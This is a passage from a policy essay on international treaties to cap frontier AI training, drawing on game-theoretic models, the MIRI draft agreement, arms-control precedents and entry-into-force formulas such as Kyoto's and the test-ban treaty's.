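|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0, because the other two stop |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 4.5 | 7 | 6 |
| 10 | 7.5 | no outsiders | 9 |

The coalition of three is stable. If a member left, the coalition would collapse and that member would lose its 0.5. A fourth state would get 1.5 by joining, but it gets 3 by staying out. In every larger coalition, a member gains 1.5 by leaving, because the others still find it worthwhile to continue. The ten states together get 22.5 out of a possible 75.

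In Barrett's fuller analysis, a self-enforcing agreement can have many members only when cooperation would add little. The same is true in the simplified version. If each state gave up 9.5 by exercising restraint, no coalition smaller than ten would act and all ten would join, but each would gain only 0.5. One remedy is a minimum participation clause, which can make each state's consent decisive.

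### Competition, hidden violations and unequal states

An outsider in Barrett's model benefits from the members' restraint but takes nothing from them. A state that kept developing AI while others stopped could also win markets, military advantages and influence at their expense. If each unrestrained state takes 0.4 from each restrained one, three members facing seven competitors would now lose 2.3 each, so they would not act. The smallest coalition worth keeping has five members, who get 0.5 each while every outsider gets 7. In larger coalitions, the gain from leaving is 5.1, compared with 1.5 without competition. Competition therefore makes staying out more attractive, but full participation is still worth 7.5 to each state because there are no outsiders to take from the members. Trade measures and benefits reserved for members could offset part of the gain from staying out.

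In Barrett's model, members also see at once when one of them has left, but a state that signed a cap on AI training might keep training in secret and count on the others to continue their restraint. In the original coalition of three, a secret violator would get 2 if nobody noticed and 0 if the others found out and ended their own restraint, compared with 0.5 for honest compliance. Cheating does better on average unless the chance of detection is at least 75%, so even the one stable coalition depends on fairly reliable inspection.

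The reliability of inspection depends on what the agreement restricts. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, published a model agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Inspectors would look for the specialised chips, which are expensive and needed by the thousand for frontier training. Any cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (16 cost about half a million dollars in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility.

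Research on better training methods is harder to track than chips because it leaves fewer physical traces. The MIRI draft would restrict some of this research and rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other means, to find violations. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) points out that a cap on computing power alone would not stop progress, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve models trained below the limit. A party could therefore suspect its rival of gaining ground even when every chip was accounted for.

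The third difference from Barrett's model is that the states are unequal. The leading state would give up more than the others under a common cap, because the others could keep catching up until they reached the cap. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead under their proposed agreement.

Inequality between states also has an advantage. Each of ten identical states can hope that the others will manage without it, but neither the United States nor China can assume this. Suppose that restraint by either one takes 2.5 from its own payoff and adds 2 to the payoff of each. If both held back, each would gain 1.5. Neither would benefit from leaving openly, because the other would then abandon restraint too. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by these two could attract nearly all other states by offering security guarantees and access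 to AI infrastructure, and by imposing sanctions where necessary. If so, the agreement depends mostly on whether the United States and China decide to join.

### How a race erodes safety

The states in Barrett's model choose only whether to restrain themselves, but in practice a developer can also go faster by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this choice. Each team has a given capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful system. The probability that this system works equals the winner's safety level. If it fails, it causes a disaster in which every team gets a payoff of 0. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 minus "enmity" to a loser, where enmity measures how much the teams dislike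 losing to each other.

When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level in equilibrium equals its lead divided by the enmity between them, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8 give a safety level of 0.5 and a 50% chance of disaster. If the leader were more careful, the follower could gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking it. Halving the lead raises the chance of disaster to 75%, while halving enmity and keeping the lead at 0.4 reduces it to zero.

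In the first case, an agreement to be fully safe would raise the leader's expected payoff from 0.5 to 1 and the follower's from 0.1 to 0.2. But the follower could break the agreement, reduce its safety to just below 0.6 and win, for an expected payoff of almost 0.6. So without enforcement, an agreement can fail even if it benefits both teams.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger increases as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. This complicates verification, because inspectors who confirm that a rival is complying may also reveal how close its capabilities are. A government that discovers a narrow gap has more reason to cut corners if the agreement collapses. Inspections that check compliance without revealing capabilities would reduce this problem.

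### How long restraint would last

In the race model, the size of the lead matters, and current estimates put the American lead at about half a year. Finke, drawing on a 2026 estimate, assumes that American models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues calculated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They thought that if both countries stopped but nobody enforced the restriction elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

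These figures measure how long others would need to reach the present frontier. Nobody knows how far that frontier is from superintelligence, so the figures don't show how long a pause would delay it. The gap in capability between the two countries can also change while the lead in months stays the same. If progress accelerates, a seven-month lead is a larger gap in capability than it was a year earlier.

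American officials describe a much longer lead in chips. Bessent said in November 2026 that China was probably "many years behind" in building its own. If Chinese developers depend on American chips to catch up, export controls could make a unilateral pause last somewhat longer than six months. The same controls also give Washington reason to think it can stay ahead without an agreement.

If the United States stopped alone, it would give up its lead for a delay of a few months. A joint halt with a second country would gain more time, but the two would have to use it to bring in others. Finke imagines a state outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips and then builds a data centre for training at the permitted limit. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale site allows twelve. Parties will want to be able to withdraw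 if an outsider gets close to completing such a data centre.

### When states prefer restraint if others restrain themselves

Barrett's model, in which a state always does better by leaving a large coalition, may misrepresent how leaders see the most dangerous forms of AI. If an uncontrolled system could kill people everywhere, a state that built it would be among the victims. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race for superintelligence also make the race extremely dangerous to it. They call this a trust dilemma (game theorists usually call it an assurance problem), in which each side would rather cooperate but must be confident that the other will too.

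An example with two states shows how much the leader's choice depends on its estimate of the danger. Suppose the payoff is 10 for winning the race safely, −10 for losing it, and −90 for each state if there is a catastrophe. If both states hold back, each gets 0. The leader expects to win 80% of the time if both race, and assumes that the chance of catastrophe is the same whether one state races or both do. The table gives the leader's expected payoffs.

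| Leader's estimate of the chance of catastrophe | Both restrain themselves | Leader races alone | Both race | Leader restrains itself alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | 7.0 | 3.1 | −12.4 |
| 8% | 0 | 2.0 | −1.7 | −16.4 |
| 20% | 0 | −10.0 | −13.2 | −26.0 |

At 3% the leader prefers a race to an agreement that everyone keeps, so better inspections would not persuade it to join. At 8% it prefers an agreement to a race, but it would do better still by racing while the other state kept its promise. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement would need penalties or rewards strong enough to remove the gain from cheating. At 20% the leader wants to stop if its rival stops and race if its rival races. It would stop if it thought there was at least a 56% chance that its rival would too, so credible verification could be enough.

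In this example, the leader starts to prefer an agreement to a race when the chance of a catastrophe is a little over 6%, and the assurance problem begins at 10%. Both thresholds depend on how bad leaders think a catastrophe would be. If they counted it as a loss of 990, the assurance problem would begin at 1%.

Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. Some company leaders also reason as the assurance model predicts. Elon Musk has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation and, according to Scher and colleagues, has indicated that he takes part in the race because he believes it would happen without him.

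Finke expects that governments with a strong belief in the danger of AI would care less about preserving their sovereignty, and the history of nuclear arms control offers some support. He recalls that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher. States later accepted International Atomic Energy Agency inspections that they might otherwise have considered too expensive or intrusive, which Finke attributes to their strong belief in the nuclear danger. But he assumes a similar belief about AI as part of a scenario in which states are already willing to negotiate, which leaves open whether present governments hold it.

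### Which account fits the leading states

That states are racing does not show which row of the table applies, because in all three rows the leader races if it expects its rival to race. Export controls do not show this either, because a government that wants to win would impose them, and so would one that would rather stop but does not trust its rival.

A government's response to a conditional offer would be better evidence of why it holds back. A state facing an assurance problem should welcome a proposal for both sides to stop under inspection, and argue mainly about the quality of the inspections. In a prisoner's dilemma, it might accept the principle but resist inspections or penalties. If it preferred the race, it would reject the proposal however well the inspections worked. Private estimates of the danger would also help, as would signs that a government was willing to make sacrifices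 for safety before anyone else had agreed to.

American conduct fits the top row best. Kratsios rejected global governance itself and dismissed existential risk, which suggests a low estimate of the danger. He did not object that global rules would be hard to verify or that China would cheat. Bessent has said that American laboratories must keep their technological lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump accepts that some elements of AI need careful management, but he opposes strict regulation. A different administration or a serious accident could change the American estimate of the danger. For now, stronger verification alone would probably not persuade the United States to join a cap.

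Xi's calls for human control sound closer to the bottom row, but China could favour a joint limit without fearing a catastrophe. If the trailing state in the example expects to win only 20% of the time, it prefers mutual restraint to a race at every level of danger, even 3%, because it would probably lose. China could also gain time to catch up if the limit bound the leader first. Beijing has backed the WAICO Agreement, whose published aims include no limits on training, and Chinese companies are building up a domestic supply of AI chips. An offer to admit foreign inspectors to Chinese data centres would be stronger evidence of China's beliefs than another call for cooperation.

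The two governments have come closest to solving an assurance problem on narrower risks. Each would suffer if the other mistook an AI incident for an attack or let an AI system start a war without a human decision, whatever its own view of superintelligence. The incident channel and the reported commitment on military decisions address those dangers with little loss of competitiveness. As officials have described them, neither arrangement includes inspections. Bessent said that the military commitment had "nothing to do with competition", which limits its value as evidence about a cap that would restrict competition directly.

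The EU ratified the Framework Convention before any other signatory, but relying on existing EU law kept the extra burden small. Its decision therefore does not show that European governments would stop training large models before their rivals did.

Even if China were willing to limit its AI development as long as it trusted the United States to do the same, it would keep racing if it believed the United States preferred to win. The same is true with the roles reversed, so a cap requires both governments to prefer mutual restraint to racing. Neither is known to have offered the other a cap that would take effect only if both accepted inspections.

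## Choosing the forum and the first members

Before anyone signs an agreement, its founders decide where to negotiate it, which states to invite and how those states will make decisions. These choices largely determine which states can block the text and which will have to apply to join later. For a cap on AI training, the founders have four main options: a United Nations treaty open to all states, a regional treaty that outsiders can join, an agreement among a coalition of willing states, or a deal between the United States and China that others then join.

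### Four ways to start

The UN General Assembly can vote to convene a treaty conference that every member state may attend. This would bring in many governments that have had little say so far. Natorski notes that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the main international work on AI governance. But nearly all of the UN's 193 members host no leading developer. They could vote for a cap that would burden them little, while the few states it would restrict stayed away. Taiwan, which produces most of the world's AI chips, is not a UN member and could not join in the usual way.

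A regional organisation already has a secretariat and members that are used to drafting treaties together. The Council of Europe relied on both for the Framework Convention and, earlier, for its 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime. The United States and Japan joined the Budapest Convention, which now has about 80 parties. Russia and China stayed out, and Russia promoted a separate UN cybercrime treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. A regional AI treaty could grow in the same way and meet the same resistance from governments that had no part in writing it.

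A coalition of willing states can work quickly and set strict rules because governments that dislike the rules do not take part in the negotiations. But its restraint matters only if its members include states with leading AI developers. Barrett's model also suggests that such a coalition may stop growing early, since outsiders benefit from its restraint without having to limit their own developers.

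A deal between the United States and China would begin with the two states whose AI developers matter most. The Partial Test Ban Treaty is a partial precedent. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom negotiated it among themselves in 1963 and then opened it to all states, and more than 100 signed within a few months. France and China, which were still building up their nuclear arsenals, refused to join and went on testing weapons in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

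### What consensus and majority votes do

In a forum that works by consensus, a decision passes unless at least one participating state formally objects. A government that dislikes a proposal can let it through by staying silent.

In any forum, a treaty binds a powerful state only if that state consents. Where the forum requires consensus, the state can also stop all the others from adopting the text. A majority vote lets the others adopt the treaty over its objection, but the state can still stay out and ignore it.

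The argument for consensus is that negotiators have to deal with a powerful state's objections while they can still change the text, which makes powerful states more likely to ratify the result. This has worked for some weapons. In 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, agreed by consensus to prohibit lasers designed to blind people permanently. The United States, Russia and China all later joined that protocol. None of them had come to depend on such lasers, so they gave up little by accepting the ban.

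### The autonomous weapons talks

The CCW's parties have had much more trouble with autonomous weapons, which identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", leaving open whether it would be legally binding. The Netherlands, as chair, developed a draft known as the rolling text.

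Support for negotiating on the basis of this draft grew quickly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 46 supporting states at the end of 2025 and 76 by September 2026. Of these, 70 were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128. Automated Decision Research also found that 130 states had at some time expressed general support for a binding instrument. Halfway through the CCW's review conference in November 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98, including states that were only open to negotiating one. A two-thirds vote of all the parties would have needed 86, but the conference worked by consensus, so it could not decide by majority.

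*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) describes the week from a pro-treaty standpoint. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday, but early in the week a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening all the operative parts of the plan were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, and some delegations wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". At about 2:00 on Saturday morning the text still included a proposal to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", but no longer specified that it would be binding. Russia reportedly also objected to that wording. By 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

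The conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the parties will decide only after the drafting whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The United States had argued for voluntary norms, Russia had argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons, and either country can still block a protocol in 2028.

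Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The Swiss government pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026).

Consensus kept both opponents, Russia and the United States, involved. At the experts' session in March 2026, Russia spoke more often than any other country, and the United States was among the five most active. They used that involvement to weaken the mandate. A cap on AI training would probably fare worse in a consensus forum, because the United States has firmly rejected international control of AI. It could object to the word "negotiate" before anyone had discussed a threshold.

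### Two treaties made without the leading powers

Løvold concludes that states serious about autonomous weapons will now have to pursue rules outside the CCW. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did this in the 1990s. In 1996 the CCW's parties could agree only to restrict landmines, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban elsewhere. The rules of the final conference, held in Oslo in 1997, allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States attended and asked for exceptions, including one for the Korean peninsula. It could have insisted on them under a consensus rule, but the other governments refused, and the United States did not sign.

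The General Assembly took a similar route with nuclear weapons. In 2016 it voted to convene a conference, which adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in July 2017 by 122 votes to one. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part. The United States, the United Kingdom and France announced at once that they did not intend ever to join.

| Talks | Decision rule | Leading military powers | Result |
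|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons (CCW, 2026) | Consensus | The United States and Russia took part and weakened the mandate | Two more years of work on an instrument of undecided legal force |
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Two-thirds vote allowed | The United States took part but did not sign; Russia and China stayed out | A binding ban with about 160 parties |
| Nuclear prohibition treaty (2017) | Vote | All nuclear-armed states stayed away | A binding ban with more than 70 parties, none of them nuclear-armed |

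The Mine Ban Treaty achieved a good deal without the great powers. Its parties have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and a country that clears its minefields protects its own people whether or not Russia does the same. The treaty also seems to have influenced some states outside it. The United States, for example, largely stopped using anti-personnel mines, although it supplied some to Ukraine in 2024. The nuclear prohibition treaty may strengthen opinion against nuclear weapons, but it has not made any existing warhead illegal, because none of its parties owns one.

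A cap on AI training is more like the nuclear case. A few states host nearly all the developers the cap would restrain, so a hundred other governments could adopt it without stopping a single large training run. A majority treaty might still be useful as a statement of what most states consider acceptable, or as a finished text that a reluctant power could accede to after a change of government.

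### The MIRI draft and its two-member council

The MIRI draft takes the fourth route and starts with the two leading powers, the United States and China. Its parties would form a coalition with two organs, an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The council would initially have only those two countries as members. It would set policy, adopt the budget, approve inspections of suspected sites and appoint the technical body's director-general. The technical body's staff would track chips, monitor training and decide which research to restrict. The council would act only by consensus, and either member could veto a decision of the technical body.

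If delay would pose a security risk, the director-general can change the computing thresholds immediately. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Scher and colleagues want this speed because algorithms keep improving. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that first required 10^24 FLOP (the draft's limit) would require about 4 × 10^22 FLOP three years later.

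Under the draft, training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who would have to be physically present. Developers could use only techniques on an approved list. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. The technical body could authorise exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. The draft also denies AI chips to non-parties, authorises force as a last resort and requires a year's notice of withdrawal.

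Scher and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario, which they do not offer as a recommendation, in which governments reach this agreement in stages. First, the two presidents would issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Officials would then set up secure channels, confidentially tell each other once a year about their most consequential systems, and give notice of the largest training runs. In a third stage, the two governments would negotiate the cap and test inspection methods on each other, while additional countries made their own safety commitments. The full agreement would take effect only after this stage. Other states could use the disclosure forms the first two had developed, and the coalition would admit as many states as possible.

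The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in 2026 resembles one element of the second stage, but their announcements did not include yearly disclosures or notice of training runs.

### What the MIRI draft would still need

None of the draft's fifteen articles covers signature, ratification, accession, entry into force or a depositary, yet three of them depend on the date of entry into force. That date determines which models count as existing ones under Article II, when the deadlines in Article V fall, and when the first review conference takes place under Article XIV. The omission is understandable, because Scher and colleagues offer the text as an illustration and expect governments to negotiate the real one. If governments adopted the text as it stands, the default rules of the Vienna Convention would fill most of the gaps, though often badly.

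| Missing clause | What would apply without it | What the drafters would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and ratification | Whatever the negotiating states could show they had intended | Who may sign, until when, and whether signature needs ratification |
| Accession | Every existing party would have to consent to each newcomer | Whether any state may accede, or only those the council admits |
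| Entry into force | All the negotiating states would have to consent first | Which states, or how many, must consent |
| Depositary | States would send their instruments directly to one another | Whether to appoint the UN Secretary-General, the technical body or several governments |
| Reservations | States could make any that were compatible with the treaty's object and purpose | Whether to prohibit them, for instance on inspections |

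The choice of depositary could be sensitive because neither the United States nor China may want the other to keep the official record. The Partial Test Ban Treaty solved a similar problem by naming all three founding governments as depositaries.

The drafters would also have to adjust the deadlines for states that join later. Article V gives each party 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to register its larger chip clusters and move them into monitored facilities. A state that acceded in the second year would have missed the deadline before it joined. The drafters could correct this by counting the 120 days from the date the agreement binds each party.

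Taiwan needs a separate arrangement. Scher and colleagues suggest modeling it on Taiwan's practice under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement that includes the United States.

Finally, the draft has no procedure for admitting other states to the council, although the word "initially" implies that they may gain seats. Adding a seat would change the governance structure, which requires an amendment approved by consensus of the council. China could therefore keep out Japan, and the United States could keep out Russia. Since each new member would have a veto, the first two members would have a further reason to keep the council small.

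### A halt that depends on audits

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty that would restrict developers less at first. It would also set a computing threshold, but developers that crossed it would face audits instead of a prohibition. Auditors would examine the model and the company's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

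A treaty of this kind should be easier for a government that is sceptical of the danger to accept. Such a government will expect its developers to pass the audits, and so will expect to lose little by joining. A more worried government gets a way to stop a dangerous project. The two can sign the same text without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

The disagreement would return when the auditors reported their results. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that testing AI models is still an immature science, and the British institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Much would therefore depend on whether danger or safety has to be proven. Righetti, whose work they review, wants tests that would show policymakers unambiguously that a model is dangerous enough to stop. Miotti and Wasil, whose work they also review, want developers to provide evidence that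 it is safe. If the results were unclear, development would continue under Righetti's approach and stop under Miotti and Wasil's.

Making AI safety institutes the treaty's enforcers would also influence which states join first. In early 2025, Scholefield and colleagues counted such institutes, or similar bodies, in the United Kingdom, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. A network built on these would leave out China. Its members would also have to agree on how to decide on pauses. The American institute could block a pause on an American model if decisions required consensus, but under majority voting foreign institutes could impose one, which the current US government would be unlikely to accept.

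The compute threshold also affects how many states need to join. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, the first threshold ranges from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousand-fold difference. Moving from the upper end to the lower would extend the treaty from a few large companies in a few countries to many smaller developers, so more governments would have to join and enforce it.

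### Starting with middle powers or with principles

Other states could also begin without the United States and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some control over how companies deploy their models, through its market, regional influence or regulation. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Amadori, Alfour and colleagues, 2025) proposes that such states form their own agreement and use their combined influence to deter any country, including a superpower, from building superintelligence.

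By that definition, middle powers cannot regulate a model at the point where a company creates it, but some of them control hardware the company needs. Scher and colleagues point out that only ASML makes the machines required for the most advanced chips, that TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced processors used in AI chips, and that two or three companies dominate the supply of specialised memory. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, and two of the main memory producers are South Korean. If the three governments acted together, they could slow the supply of new chips to both superpowers.

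They could do less about the chips already installed, and China is building its own supply chain. The coalition would also be vulnerable to pressure on individual members. South Korea and Taiwan rely on American military support, and either superpower could offer one member favourable terms to defect. The plan seems more useful as a way to bring the two powers into negotiations than as a substitute for their participation.

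The United Kingdom has proposed starting with principles. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

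The G20's membership is useful because it includes the United States, China, the EU, India, Japan, South Korea and Russia. Its declarations are normally political promises, and it works by consensus, so a compact would need wording that both Trump and Xi could accept. Human control is a promising subject, since Xi has endorsed it and Bessent has reported a bilateral commitment on human involvement in military decisions. Independent checks will be harder to agree on. Agreed definitions of a serious incident or an adequate check could later go into a treaty, but the topics announced for the compact do not include a limit on training.

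### Objections to a two-power start

The most obvious difficulty with the MIRI draft is legitimacy, because two governments would make rules for all the parties and the others would have few means of stopping them. The council must send proposed amendments to every party with an explanation, but they take effect once the council's members agree. The accompanying commentary says that revisions need "substantial support from the parties", but the article itself does not require it. The two powers would also supervise fairly ordinary work. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes about a week on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, so a university in Brazil could need permission from an American and a Chinese inspector for one.

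Scher and colleagues reply that decision-making power in the agreement reflects geopolitical realities, and that a small council can respond faster as the technology changes. Other parties could recommend amendments, attend review conferences every three years and join some council debates when invited. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) supports the underlying view that the superpowers must work together, because otherwise AI itself might win the race.

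The nuclear precedent only partly supports this reply. Although the NPT gives five states a privileged position, 191 states have joined it. But the other states won concessions during the negotiations, including a commitment by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. An amendment to the NPT needs the support of a majority of all parties and the consent of the nuclear powers, and it binds only the states that ratify it. Scher and colleagues compare their council to the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors, which oversees nuclear inspections. That board has 35 members and makes most decisions by majority vote.

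Other states might also suspect the two leaders of protecting their own position. The cap would apply equally to all new models, but models trained before it would stay in use. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. American and Chinese companies could continue to sell access to their existing models, while a newcomer in India could not train a competitor. Developers have released many of these models for anyone to download, which partly offsets the disadvantage.

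A two-member council also creates a consensus problem within the agreement. Both members must approve an inspection of a suspected site, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this because its executive council can stop such an inspection only by a three-quarters majority, and neither the state that requested it nor the state under suspicion takes part in the decision. The MIRI draft relies instead on permanent monitoring of declared facilities and on the two powers' own intelligence services, which might reveal a secret data centre but could not get inspectors inside.

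Supporters can fairly answer that no design would make the agreement independent of the two powers, because a cap would fail if either left. That is a good reason to give each a veto over weakening the cap, but a weaker one for letting them impose new duties on everyone else or letting each refuse inspection. The drafters could let the two-member council make urgent changes to the thresholds and require a wider vote of the parties for new obligations. They could also adopt the chemical weapons rule for inspections. Both changes would give other states more reason to join, but the second would require Washington and Beijing to accept inspections they could not stop.

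## Deciding when the agreement takes effect

A government that consents to a cap on AI training before its rivals do could be bound alone, unless the treaty has a minimum participation clause. The formula negotiators choose for this clause also determines which governments can stop the treaty from taking effect.

### Formulas that treaties have used

The Chemical Weapons Convention was to take effect 180 days after the 65th ratification, which Hungary deposited on 31 October 1996. Neither the United States nor Russia, the two countries with the largest stockpiles, had ratified by then. Hungary's deposit gave the United States a deadline, because a state that joined late would have little say in setting up the inspectorate. The United States deposited its ratification four days before the treaty took effect in April 1997, and Russia followed in November. A count like this can put pressure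 on a holdout, but the treaty would have taken effect without either country. The Framework Convention also uses a count, requiring five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members.

Other treaties add a condition about how much of the problem the ratifying states cause. The Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, required 11 ratifications from states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of those chemicals in 1986. The Paris Agreement required 55 parties that together accounted for 55% of global greenhouse gas emissions. In the emissions figures used for this test, China produced about 20% and the United States 18%, so the rest of the world could have met the condition without them.

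The strictest formula requires ratification by every state on a list, such as the 44 named in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) required ratification by a few named states and a set number of others.

| Treaty | Condition | Opened for signature | In force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | The United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and 40 others | July 1968 | March 1970 | Both superpowers in from the start; China and France joined in 1992 |
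| Montreal Protocol | 11 ratifications, two-thirds of 1986 consumption | September 1987 | January 1989 | Took effect on the planned date |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 65 states | January 1993 | April 1997 | Took effect before Russia had joined |
| Test-ban treaty | 44 named states | September 1996 | Not in force | Nine of the 44 missing |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 parties, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | March 1998 | February 2005 | Took effect without the United States |
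| Paris Agreement | 55 parties, 55% of global emissions | April 2016 | November 2016 | The United States and China both in from the start |

### How Russia came to decide Kyoto's fate

The *Kyoto Protocol* limited the emissions of industrialised countries. An official table published with its text fixed each country's share of 1990 emissions in advance to prevent later disputes. The United States had 36.1% and Russia 17.4%.

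Neither the United States nor Russia could block the treaty alone. In 2001, however, the Bush administration pulled out, arguing that compliance would cost too much and that the protocol was unfair in what it allowed developing countries, according to Physics Today's *Russia to Ratify Climate Protocol* (2004). The remaining countries had 63.9% between them, but only 46.5% without Russia, which was not enough. By the end of 2002, the EU's members, Japan, Canada and others had brought the total to about 44%, and only the United States or Russia was large enough to close the gap.

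The American withdrawal also "galvanized" the treaty's supporters, according to Boisson de Chazournes in *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, and they completed the detailed rules in Marrakesh in November 2001. Russia obtained its first concession there. Countries could count some of the carbon absorbed by their managed forests towards their targets, and Russia asked for more than its limit of about 17.6 megatons of carbon a year. One version of the United Nations' *Forest management activities under Article 3.4 of the Kyoto Protocol* (2001) raises the limit to 25 megatons, while another has 33, the figure governments adopted. A footnote explains the near-doubling as the correction of "an error".

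The American refusal made Russia's consent more valuable to other countries but reduced what Russia could gain from the treaty. Russia had plenty of emission credits to sell, because its target was its 1990 level and its emissions had fallen by about 30% in the following decade as Soviet-era industry collapsed. But the United States would have been the largest buyer. In 2001, economists estimated that Russia could earn between $4 billion and $35 billion a year from sales. By 2004, after the United States had refused to join, an estimate put the figure between $150 million and $2 billion.

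Henry and Sundstrom argue in *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol* (2007) that President Putin then delayed to get something better. His prime minister announced in September 2002 that Russia would ratify, but Putin kept the question open for two more years. Real doubt probably caused some of the delay, since his chief economic adviser insisted that the limits would stifle economic growth.

The better offer concerned the World Trade Organization (WTO), which Russia wanted to join. The EU had made its support conditional on Russia raising domestic energy prices to world levels. In April 2004, a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2004) described Kyoto as a "big, valuable card" for winning a concession. On 21 May the EU dropped the demand and backed Russia's entry, while Russia pledged to move ahead with ratification, according to AFP's *EU offers backing for Russian WTO entry, gets Kyoto pledge* (2004).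 Putin denied that there had been a formal bargain but said the EU's willingness to accommodate Russia would help. Neither side officially acknowledged a link, but the timing and Putin's remark make one likely. Henry and Sundstrom think he also wanted to look like a cooperative partner of Europe.

Russia deposited its instrument on 18 November 2004, and Kyoto entered into force ninety days later. The EU had promised to support Russia's bid to join the WTO, but other members still had demands, and Russia did not join until 2012. In return for the EU's support, the other parties got a treaty in force, but Russia's target required no cuts before 2012. The founders of an AI treaty could face similar bargaining. If one large state refused to join and a share formula made another's participation essential, the second could ask for advanced chips or relief from sanctions, and might accept only a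 cap that its developers were unlikely to reach.

### The test-ban treaty's nine missing states

The negotiators of the test-ban treaty wanted it to take effect only once every country that might build a bomb had ratified it. According to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament organisation, they listed the 44 members of the Conference on Disarmament that had nuclear power or research reactors. The treaty takes effect 180 days after the last of them ratifies. India objected that the list put pressure on its sovereignty and blocked consensus on the text in 1996, so the treaty's supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly.

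The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) gave the position at the end of August 2026. The nine missing states were:

- the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel, which have signed but not ratified;
- India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not signed;
- Russia, which ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023.

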